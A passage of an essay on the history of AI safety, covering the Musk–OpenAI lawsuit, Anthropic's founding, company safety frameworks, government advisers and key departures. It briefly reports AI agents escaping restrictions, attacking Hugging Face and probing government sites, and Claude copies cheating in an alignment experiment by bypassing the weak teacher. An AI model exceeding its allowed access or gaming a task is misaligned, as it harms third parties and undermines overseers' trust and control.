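Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman of "stealing a charity". In May 2026 a nine-person jury in Oakland unanimously rejected the case in less than two hours. Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains that the case failed because Musk had waited too long to sue. The limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. The jury was only advisory, but Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* reports that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims as "untimely". SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that an antitrust question remained open and Musk's lawyer was preparing an appeal.

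The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether OpenAI betrayed its original mission. The evidence is more useful to a historian, because it shows that Musk, the founder who later sued to defend the charity, also thought a charity could not compete on donations alone. OpenAI's lawyers argued that by 2018 he had accepted that it probably needed a for-profit arm to pay for computing power. In one of the emails Fortune quotes, he wrote, "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it."

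### Anthropic

OpenAI announced in December 2020 that Amodei was leaving and that he and some colleagues planned a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". AI Business reported in *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) that at least eleven OpenAI employees had joined Anthropic by June 2021, including his sister Daniela, who had been vice-president of safety and policy. Several of the founders have since said that they left over disagreements about safety and trust, but the public statements at the time were polite and contained little about either.

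Tallinn led Anthropic's first investment round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic also listed as investors Moskovitz, the statistician James McClave, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation with ties to effective altruism. Bankman-Fried led the second round, in 2022, and Anthropic named two of his FTX colleagues among the other investors. Much of the company's early money therefore came from people who were also funding AI safety, or said they intended to.

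Those investors were probably replaceable. The founders included several people who had built GPT-3, venture capital was plentiful in 2021, and by 2023 Google and ordinary venture firms were investing. But investors with no interest in safety might have demanded a product sooner. Like Thiel's investment in DeepMind, the early money mattered mainly for about the first two years.

Anthropic depended on OpenAI more than OpenAI had depended on DeepMind, because Anthropic's founders learned to build large models at OpenAI and left as a group. Without Amodei, some researchers would probably still have left OpenAI to start companies, as many did later. But it seems unlikely that anyone else would have founded a laboratory in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. OpenAI might have been more careful if the founders had stayed, so their leaving may have offset part of Anthropic's contribution to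 safety.

### Did safety advocates start the race?

Some critics blame Yudkowsky and the effective altruists for the AI race that the two were trying to prevent. They argue that Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first investor, and that fear of DeepMind, together with Bostrom's book, led Musk and Altman to found OpenAI. OpenAI then scaled up language models and released ChatGPT, which forced Google and Meta to respond, while dissidents from OpenAI founded Anthropic, another competitor. 80,000 Hours also recommended jobs at the labs, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. On this view, some people who worried about AI may have made dangerous systems arrive a couple of years sooner.

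Each step is plausible, and the emails support the claim about DeepMind particularly well. But a chain of plausible steps can be weak as a whole. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 70% chance that DeepMind needed Yudkowsky's introduction, a 70% chance that OpenAI needed DeepMind, and the same chance that large language models needed OpenAI and that the race needed ChatGPT. If these chances are independent, the chance that the race needed Yudkowsky's introduction is

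0.7⁴ ≈ 24%

If each step had a 90% probability, the combined probability would be 66%. The calculation is too favorable to the advocates in one respect, because it ignores timing. If each company was founded a year earlier than it otherwise would have been, the race may also have started earlier, though by less than the sum of those years if other companies were making progress at the same time.

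The advocates' defenders often reply that somebody worse would have built AGI first. Ngo objects to that excuse for launching ChatGPT, and his objection also applies to founding the laboratories, because the rivals the founders feared often had similar worries. Altman and Musk wanted to beat Google, where Hassabis and Legg led the AGI effort. In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI existed partly to prevent an "AGI dictatorship" under Hassabis, and that Musk's plan for the company could make Musk a dictator instead. Musk later founded xAI to compete with OpenAI. The founders started each new laboratory partly because they feared leaving AGI to the wrong person, and in doing so they gave the other founders another competitor to fear.

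### Would others have scaled up language models?

Much of the necessary research came from companies whose leaders did not share these worries. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. That year, researchers at Baidu, the Chinese search company, showed that errors fall predictably as models and datasets grow, more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known paper on the subject. DeepMind's leaders did have these worries, but the company underestimated scaling around 2019 and fell behind for a while, as the *Book review* notes. Its staff dismissed OpenAI's work as brute force.

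The sizes of the models give a rough idea of how far ahead OpenAI was. Its GPT-2 of February 2019 had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. A year later Microsoft announced a model with 17 billion, about 11 times as many. OpenAI then announced GPT-3 in May 2020, with 175 billion. If other companies had kept growing at the same rate as in that first year, getting from 17 billion to 175 billion would have taken them

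ln(175/17) / ln(17/1.5) ≈ 0.96 years

so they would have reached GPT-3's size in about January 2021, eight months after OpenAI. That is within the estimate of six to twelve months from the debate over a world without the early advocates. But it is probably too short for a world without OpenAI, because some of the other companies' growth was imitation. Nvidia, for example, built a larger copy of GPT-2 in 2019. A delay of one to two years seems more reasonable.

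OpenAI may have made more difference by releasing a chatbot than by building one. Google had a capable chatbot in 2020 but kept it from the public. Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientists, two weeks before ChatGPT and withdrew it after three days of criticism. The large companies had reputations to protect and were slow to release chatbots, though a popular one would surely have appeared eventually.

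### Would the alternative have been worse?

Google had no chatbot on the market in 2022 and was, for whatever reason, behaving more cautiously than OpenAI. This counts against the claim that founders who worried about AI made the industry safer, because OpenAI, which began with safety as a requirement, helped to make Google hurry. When Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine in February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wanted people to know that "we made them dance", meaning Google.

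There is also a good argument in the founders' favor. In May 2023 Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of a profitable industry would normally have denied any such risk, which would have made it easier for politicians to ignore the scientists. Hinton and Bengio would probably have warned of the risk no matter who built the models, but people rarely give such warnings about a product they sell, and nobody has found a substitute for warnings from the sellers.

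Whether the founders did more good than harm depends on how much they sped up AI and how much better they behaved than other developers would have. Suppose they brought AI forward by 12 months, and each month of lost preparation adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. Their companies' conduct would have to lower the risk by at least 2.4 points to offset this, or 1.2 points if they brought AI forward by only six months. Both sides tend to argue about the acceleration, for which there is at least some evidence. The improvement in conduct is harder to estimate, and the best way to start is to compare the companies.

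### How the companies have behaved

Most leading AI companies now have a safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. Comparing when each company published its first version is a simple way to test whether founders' beliefs matter.

| Company | Early view of the danger | First framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founded to work on safety | September 2023 |
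| OpenAI | Altman: probably the greatest threat to humanity (2015) | December 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Legg: the number one risk this century (2011) | May 2024 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: fears of AI are far-fetched (2016) | February 2025 |
| xAI | Musk: potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons (2014) | February 2025 (draft) |

The first four fit the idea well. Musk doesn't, since he had warned about AI for longer than Altman and his company, xAI, still came last. This may be because xAI was founded only in 2023 and had to catch up with its competitors. Or a founder's beliefs may matter less than whether he hires people who share them and lets those people constrain him.

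Meta and xAI also had a deadline, because at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 they had joined other companies in promising to publish frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025. They might never have published any without that promise, so the table may understate the difference between them and Anthropic. Since January 2026, a California law has required the largest developers to publish such frameworks, so having one is no longer evidence about a company's founders.

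The companies' actions in 2026 are harder to interpret. In February Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The pledge was the best-known promise any of these companies had made, and the company with the most safety-minded founders gave it up because of competition. This is the strongest evidence so far for Ngo's view that firms under the same pressures end up behaving alike.

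OpenAI, which critics often accuse of abandoning safety, slowed down more visibly. It reports in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It announced a broader pause in September (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026). It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests, according to Reuters.

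These pauses were expensive, but they came after OpenAI's own agents had escaped their restrictions and, in July, probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Any company might have paused after that, whoever had founded it. A company with weaker models or less close monitoring will also discover fewer incidents and have fewer reasons to pause. Judging companies by how often they pause therefore rewards those that had accidents and may penalise those that prevented them.

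The chief executives' public statements fit their histories better. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the outside evaluators. The news agency ANI reported that Altman agreed and promised to match that commitment, and that Musk posted "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down, but pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns. So Amodei, Altman and Musk, who had worried about AI for a decade, favoured the appeal, and Zuckerberg, who had not, was unconvinced. However, Musk gave up nothing by agreeing, while Meta made a real sacrifice by delaying its model, even though its founder had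 dismissed the danger.

Hassabis had made a similar complaint in June, at an event described by Stanford GSB (2026). He said AGI was arriving in "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history, warned of a race to the bottom and asked for "smart regulation". Executives have an interest in blaming competition for their own choices. Still, if he is right, a founder's beliefs have the most effect when a company has few competitors, and the comparison should give more weight to the early years.

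OpenAI and Anthropic each held back a model, and in both cases a competitor released something comparable within a year. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse, and did not release it until November. Google published a model seven times as large in October. Anthropic trained its first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, according to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. No law or accident forced either company to wait, so their founders' worries probably explain the decisions.

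## What individual advisers changed in government

AI companies can choose how careful to be, but only governments can make rules for all of them. Few politicians know much about AI, so they depend on advisers. An adviser may draft the text that a politician signs, including details that look technical but determine which companies a rule affects. An adviser may also choose whom the government consults. In a crisis, when politicians want to act quickly, an adviser with a finished proposal has an advantage.

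The usual statement of this last point comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who thought that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". Ngo quotes him when arguing for policy work, and gives the example of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank that influenced Margaret Thatcher. But Britain might well have moved some way toward free-market policies without the institute, since a Labour government in New Zealand adopted many policies similar to Thatcher's from 1984.

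Some invented numbers show what a ready proposal is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a crisis that makes politicians act, and a good proposal raises the chance of a good law in that crisis from 20% to 50%. Over five years the chance of at least one crisis is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

so someone who keeps a proposal ready for that long raises the chance of a good law by 0.41 × 30, or about 12 percentage points. If somebody else has an equally good proposal ready, the gain is close to zero.

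Ngo expected AI to cause such a crisis within a few decades, and thought policy advisers would then have real influence. ChatGPT came out about four years after he wrote this.

### Britain

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, seems to have made the main decisions himself. O'Malley (2023), in *What did the bletchley ai summit actually achieve?*, calls the Bletchley summit his "brainchild" and thinks he wanted a political legacy and a leading role for Britain. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes a meeting in May 2023 at which Sunak surprised Altman, Hassabis and Amodei by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He invited them to the summit, and each agreed to give his government early access to new models. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so Britain would probably have acted prominently on it whoever advised him.

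Two advisers helped determine what Rishi Sunak's government did about AI safety. Matt Clifford, who invests in start-ups and chaired a government research agency, had introduced Sunak to Sam Altman shortly before Sunak became prime minister. According to TIME's profile of Clifford, he helped design the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team for safety research, and led negotiations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, was a technology investor and an early backer of Anthropic. In April 2023 he had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that he later sold his Anthropic stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

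Somebody would probably have suggested the taskforce in 2023 even without Clifford, because the idea was not especially original. The taskforce's designers copied the Vaccine Taskforce that Britain had set up during the pandemic, and the UK government promised Hogarth the same "delegated authority" in *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. In July 2026 another prime minister, Andy Burnham, copied the vaccine model again for a new AI taskforce with a different chair.

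The advisers' influence is easier to see in the design of the summit, which Clifford explained a week later to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023). The organisers invited China to a broad first day and to a ministers' meeting on the second, but held a separate session on safety testing for "like-minded" countries. China could therefore sign the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and 26 other countries, without taking part in talks on security. The organisers also persuaded Bengio to chair an international report on the science of AI safety. His team published the first full version in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

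Another organiser could easily have excluded China or picked a chair who was less worried than Bengio. Critics disliked this influence. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble*, published before the summit, Gill mentioned complaints about "a narrow cast list" and a focus on hypothetical dangers. Clifford told the MPs that the agenda had also covered bias, discrimination and election interference.

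The companies limited what any adviser could achieve. TIME reports that Britain asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and that the companies refused. Officials dropped the request and privately admitted that it had been a mistake. The two sides agreed that the government would test the models on the companies' own computers, and the companies promised not to log the tests.

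Sunak's taskforce has survived two changes of prime minister, so it does not depend on one politician's enthusiasm. It had become the AI Safety Institute by the time he lost the election of July 2024. Labour kept it, renamed it the AI Security Institute, and gave it £240 million in 2025, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* announced in July 2026 that the institute would move into Burnham's own office, and in October his government promised it another £120 million. Henry de Zoete, who had been Sunak's adviser on AI, was one of the two directors who signed the institute's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* in November.

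Its powers have grown much less than its budget. It still cannot compel a company to do anything, and News Times reports that its researchers do not learn how the leading models are trained. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by September 2026.

Clifford came back to advise Keir Starmer, the new Labour prime minister, on a plan for economic growth through AI. Starmer accepted all 50 of Clifford's recommendations, according to the Kennedy Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*. Clifford had previously worked on safety for Sunak, and his move to growth suggests that the prime ministers set the goals and he worked out how to pursue them.

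### The United States

Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown professor of cybersecurity, joined the White House in 2021. As President Biden's special adviser on AI, he was responsible for coordinating the administration's work on the subject, according to the Federalist Society's *Ben Buchanan*. The main result was the executive order of 30 October 2023. According to Dougall and Ostrowski's *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), the order required developers of the largest models to share their safety test results with the government and also placed duties on cloud providers.

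Biden would almost certainly have issued some order without Buchanan. Fortune (2023) reports that the Cabinet discussed AI at two meetings, as did the president's science council, and that Biden let a 30-minute final review run to 70 minutes. Former President Obama also helped by contacting companies, campaigners and academics (Good Morning America, *Obama helped President Biden draft AI executive order*). With this many people involved, it is hard to credit the order to one adviser.

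The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* claims that the RAND Corporation, a think tank with funding from Open Philanthropy, "heavily shaped" President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. RAND's ideas may well have shaped the parts on dangerous models, but other people wrote the parts on civil rights, jobs, privacy, immigration and much else.

Staff and outside experts mattered most for the details of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Its reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Both details determined what the order could do, and few politicians would have thought of either.

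President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025. The American safety institute survived under a new name without the word "safety", but Mint puts its budget at $10 million a year, compared with about £66 million for the British one. The 10²⁶ figure also survived, because California's legislators had put it in their bills, so whoever chose it in 2023 has had a more lasting effect than the president who signed the order.

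### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described another route to influence. The Horizon Institute for Public Service was using money from Open Philanthropy to pay more than a dozen fellows to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators who were helping the majority leader with AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licences for developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

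Critics called this a conflict of interest, since Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, and feared it would distract from harms AI was already causing. Horizon replied that it did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk or send them to particular offices. However, Politico found that Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks in a 2022 document. Open Philanthropy also wrote there that candidates did not need any particular worldview.

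The report shows that fellows had access, but not that they changed what senators did. Senator Martin Heinrich's office said that he made the decisions and that his fellow always worked under senior staff. An office that turned down a Horizon fellow could have taken one from TechCongress or the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which run similar programmes. If it had taken nobody, it might have relied more on lobbyists. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said that government needs its own experts partly so that companies cannot overpower it.

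The failure of licensing suggests that having a proposal ready may not be enough if its opponents are better organised. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at RAND, wrote that he had shared a detailed licensing plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. Altman was recommending licences too. Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley included the idea in their framework that September, but Congress never passed it. By the following year, IBM, Meta and other companies were lobbying hard against such rules, according to Politico's *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*. ChatGPT had created interest but had not caused a disaster, and Representative Ted Lieu, who had once been "freaked out" by advanced AI, now said he would need to know exactly what harm a law was supposed to prevent.

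### The European Union

The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in April 2021, regulated AI by its use, for example in hiring or policing. It contained no special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different jobs. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pointed out the gap, and national governments were drafting ways to fill it before ChatGPT came out. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of such models.

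France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these duties with self-regulation that November. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and held shares in it, campaigned against strict rules. Well-connected advisers can therefore weaken a law as well as strengthen it. Negotiators kept binding rules in the final deal that December.

Europe would probably have regulated these models whoever the advisers were. Its legislators were halfway through writing an AI law when ChatGPT became the best-known AI product in the world, and leaving it out would have been odd. The process involved 27 governments and hundreds of legislators, and no single person had a role like Clifford's. Europe still produced stricter binding rules than Britain or the United States, which is good evidence that a government can act without an adviser like Clifford or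 Buchanan.

The details could still have been very different. The act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the American figure. If the computing power behind the largest models grows about 4.5 times a year, they take

ln(10) / ln(4.5) ≈ 1.5 years

to get from the European threshold to the American one. The officials and legislators who settled on the lower number brought the stricter duties forward by about a year and a half. Bengio had some influence here as well, because he chaired one of the groups that wrote the code of practice explaining how companies can comply.

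### California

In 2024 the state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. The lobbying arm of Hendrycks's non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down their models. The state could have sued developers whose breaches caused severe harm. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill, as did more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies.

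California's SB 1047 passed the legislature, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 despite its many famous supporters. He objected that it covered only large models and might hold back innovation, according to Scripps News.

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly criticised SB 1047, to lead an advisory working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about safety, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Wiener rewrote his next bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it that September. The new law left out SB 1047's audit and shutdown requirements.

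If Wiener had never taken up the subject, some large state would probably still have regulated the companies within a year or two of when California did. New York passed a similar law in 2025 with different sponsors. Wiener looks harder to replace than this suggests because he tried again within months of the veto and was willing to accept much less. Li and her colleagues had more effect on what the law required, and Newsom could have chosen many other people who might have written a different report.

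### Did other governments do the same?

By November 2024 there were ten institutes like Britain's, according to AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*. Most were not set up independently, so their number is weak evidence that governments would have created them anyway. TIME says that the United States, Singapore and Japan copied Britain. Like the early arguments for AI extinction risk, the institutes may come largely from one source.

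China is a better comparison, because its government had none of these advisers. Clifford told MPs that China's rules were already much stricter than any in the West, partly because a state without free speech has to control what models say. China introduced rules on generative AI by August 2023, before the Bletchley summit. So ChatGPT was enough to make a government act quickly, but not to make it focus on catastrophic risk. Advisers may well explain why Britain focused on that risk.

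Trump's administration had advisers with the opposite views. *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026) describes how the venture capital firm became a key adviser to the White House and favoured minimal regulation. Fortune (2025) reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Open Philanthropy of buying a "propaganda" campaign. He cited polls in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence about the effect of grants.

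### Letters, briefings and incidents in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a public letter, about ten times as many as had backed SB 1047 two years earlier and roughly as many people as worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Companies would find it hard to replace all these employees, which gives them a kind of power that an outside expert lacks. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and the letter is better evidence of what the employees wanted than of what they were able to change.

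Public protest was still small. Transformer estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched on AI companies' offices in San Francisco that March.

Prominent individuals still had access that hardly anyone else could have got. Hinton briefed members of Congress in September, and Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council on the 23rd, the Associated Press reported. But Hinton had been giving similar warnings since 2023, so his fame cannot explain why politicians became so much more interested that autumn.

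The incidents are a better explanation. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and later reports revealed further escapes. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on safety. Two weeks earlier, according to Axios, Trump had said that the one guardrail AI needed was a strong, smart president. Neither he nor his advisers had wanted to regulate AI, so the accord is some of the best evidence that incidents can lead a government to act, whoever is advising it. Amodei's call to slow down that month may also have helped, since a president can more easily make an agreement with companies that have already asked for one.

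The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. A government with different advisers might have used the same crisis to pass a law, since proposals for one already existed.

Britain also reacted to incidents, but it already had an institution to fund. LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to 'let rip' with AI* reports that flaws OpenAI's technology had found in PHP, a widely used programming language, led to the temporary shutdown of 32 government services in October 2026. Days later the government announced the extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the package to growing concern about such incidents, although officials must have planned much of the budget before the shutdown. Without the institute that Sunak, Clifford and Hogarth had set up three years earlier, the money would have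 had to go to a new body or to one with less experience of testing models.

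## What happened when central people left

Britain's AI institute continued after Rishi Sunak, the prime minister who created it, left office. Departures like his are the nearest thing this history has to an experiment on whether individuals were irreplaceable. If someone was, the work should decline after they leave and not recover, whereas any decline should be brief if others could do the job.

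Resignations are poor tests of influence, however, because people often leave organisations that are already failing. Others leave once they have trained a successor, which makes them look less important than they were. Illness and sudden death are better tests, since their timing rarely depends on how well the work is going. Most of AI safety's central figures are still alive, so the best evidence comes from other fields.

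### Star scientists

In *Superstar Extinction* (2008), Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. They compared the publications of these scientists' surviving co-authors (5,267 pairs of eminent scientist and co-author) with those of similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died, giving more weight to papers in frequently cited journals.

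After a star died, the surviving co-authors' output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall became clear only three or four years after the death, perhaps because the star's last ideas took time to run out. Stars had an average of 47 co-authors, so if the co-authors were equally productive, their combined loss equaled the entire output of two to four of them, not counting the papers the star would have written.

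The largest fall, 12.2%, was among co-authors who worked on the topics closest to the star's. Co-authors of stars who sat on government grant panels did not lose the most, as would be expected if the stars had mattered mainly for their connections. Azoulay and colleagues concluded that the surviving co-authors were missing the star's ideas, though they could not rule out the loss of other favours, such as a recommendation to a journal editor.

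The later *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) covered the deaths of 452 star scientists and looked at whole subfields, including people who had never worked with the star. After the death, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so in a subfield that produced 100 papers a year, they would write about 2 fewer and other people about 8 more. These figures exclude the star's own papers, so they do not show that the subfield gained overall, but the newcomers' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

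The newcomers mostly came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's central questions but seldom built on the star's work. Outsiders had apparently stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Stars do not seem to have kept them out by controlling grants or journals. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

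A star researcher can help the people nearby and hold back people who would have taken different approaches. After a founder leaves AI safety, former colleagues may truthfully report a loss even if the field gains, because the people who benefit have not yet joined it.

AI safety might not gain as much as biology did, however. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's collaborators were a close group or had influence over funding and publication, and critics describe AI safety this way. Azoulay and colleagues also warn against applying their findings to fields with very small teams, like pure mathematics, or very expensive equipment, like particle physics. AI safety has both theorists who work almost alone and laboratories that need enormous computers.

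### National leaders

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used the same idea to study economic growth. They found 57 national leaders who had died in office of natural causes or in accidents since 1945, and compared growth in the five years before and after each death. They left out assassinations because a bad economy might provoke them.

The average change in growth was almost zero. But leaders could still have mattered, because a good leader's death may slow growth and a bad leader's death may speed it up. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel and grew by 2.4% a year after he died. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. Their variance turned out to be 31% higher than it would have been if leaders made no difference. Let σ be the usual variation in annual growth (6 percentage points), T the number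 of years on each side of the death, and J the ratio of the actual variance to the expected one. The effect of a leader who is one standard deviation better than average is then

θ = σ × √((J − 1)/T) = 6 × √(0.31/5) ≈ 1.5

percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect. The formula assumes that leaders and their successors are no more alike than leaders picked at random. If a leader always handed over to someone similar, the test would find nothing, however much leaders mattered. The same problem arises when the head of an institute hands over to a loyal deputy.

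The effect was larger for autocrats, at 2.1 points, and strongest for those without political parties or a legislature to restrain them. Jones and Olken found no effect in democracies, though they had few democratic leaders to study. As *Leader Value Added* points out, evidence that leaders matter in general does not show much about what any particular leader contributed.

### What one departure can show

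In AI safety, nobody has a sample of 57 or 112 departures. Suppose a research group's output normally varies by 20% from year to year. If someone compares the five years before a departure with the five years after, chance alone will typically produce a difference of

20% × √(2/5) ≈ 13%

which is enough to hide the 5–8% fall that star scientists' co-authors suffered. Most of the important departures in AI safety have also happened since 2023, too recently for a slow decline to show. These cases can reveal only drastic effects, such as a team closing.

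| Who left | What stopped | What continued | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | The Superalignment team | Similar research, partly at Anthropic | John Schulman, for three months |
| Christiano, Alignment Research Center, April 2024 | His own research there | The centre's main programme | Jacob Hilton |
| Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy, 2023–2025 | His leadership of its AI strategy | Grants, which grew | Alexander Berger |
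| Bostrom, Oxford, April 2024 | The Future of Humanity Institute | Its researchers' work, elsewhere | Nobody |
| Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI, July 2026 | A separate line of command for safety | The safety teams | Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain as interim head |

### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), the plan was to build a trustworthy AI that could do alignment research as well as a human, then use it to solve the rest of the problem, all within four years. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned on the same day in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team within days.

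The team was already in trouble before its leaders left, so this is a less clear case of key-person dependence than it looks. Key-person dependence is an organisation's reliance on one person (here two) whose departure would change or end its work. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to half a dozen people who knew the team's work. They said that it never got close to 20%, and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Most said the shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, although one said the team had been short of chips from the start. Sutskever had played no part in running the team since that month, so it had lost one leader six months before it closed. The other, Leike, left partly because it was struggling. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike complained publicly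 about the same shortage.

The sources also told Kahn that Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win arguments about chips. OpenAI replaced him as chief scientist on the day he left, and four months later it released its first reasoning model, o1, which it had started developing while he was there. OpenAI therefore found it easier to replace him as a researcher than as the safety team's protector.

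OpenAI said it would absorb the team's work into its other research, Quartz reported. Schulman, another co-founder, took over responsibility for alignment but left for Anthropic in August, according to Fortune (2024). Sutskever founded a company, Safe Superintelligence, which revealed almost nothing about its research in its first year.

Leike joined Anthropic the same month he resigned, to "continue the superalignment mission", he wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2024). His new team worked on much the same topics. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment close to the 2023 plan. Nine copies of Claude looked for better ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. This setup was a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves, a problem on which the Superalignment team had published work in December 2023.

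Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the best the strong model could do in a week of work. The copies of Claude closed 97% of it after five more days, for about $18,000. However, their best method made no statistically significant difference to one of Anthropic's commercial models, and some of the copies tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer.

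The research programme has therefore continued without the team. It is less clear that the programme depended on Leike, because Anthropic was already working on the supervision of stronger models in 2022. OpenAI certainly lost more than the field did. Suppose Ruth moves from one laboratory to another, and her safety work is worth 100 at both. If her replacement's work is worth 70, her old employer loses 30. But the field gains 70 if the replacement is new to AI safety, and nothing if they gave up an equally useful safety job. This example assumes that Ruth's old team stays together, but the Superalignment team did not.

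### Christiano's two departures

Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021, and Leike arrived that month to work on alignment. OpenAI kept using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique Christiano had helped develop, and less than two years later launched ChatGPT, which was trained with it. This smooth handover counts against Soares's view that colleagues cannot carry on an original researcher's work. But by 2021 the technique was public and mostly needed engineering, whereas Soares was thinking of unfinished conceptual research.

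The Alignment Research Center is a better test, because Christiano founded it to pursue his own theoretical ideas. In April 2024 the US government named him head of safety at its new AI Safety Institute, and his colleague Jacob Hilton took over the centre. Its researchers kept looking for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, and that October they published ways to estimate the chance of outputs too rare to find by ordinary testing. The centre's other main project, METR, had become independent in 2023 and continued to grow.

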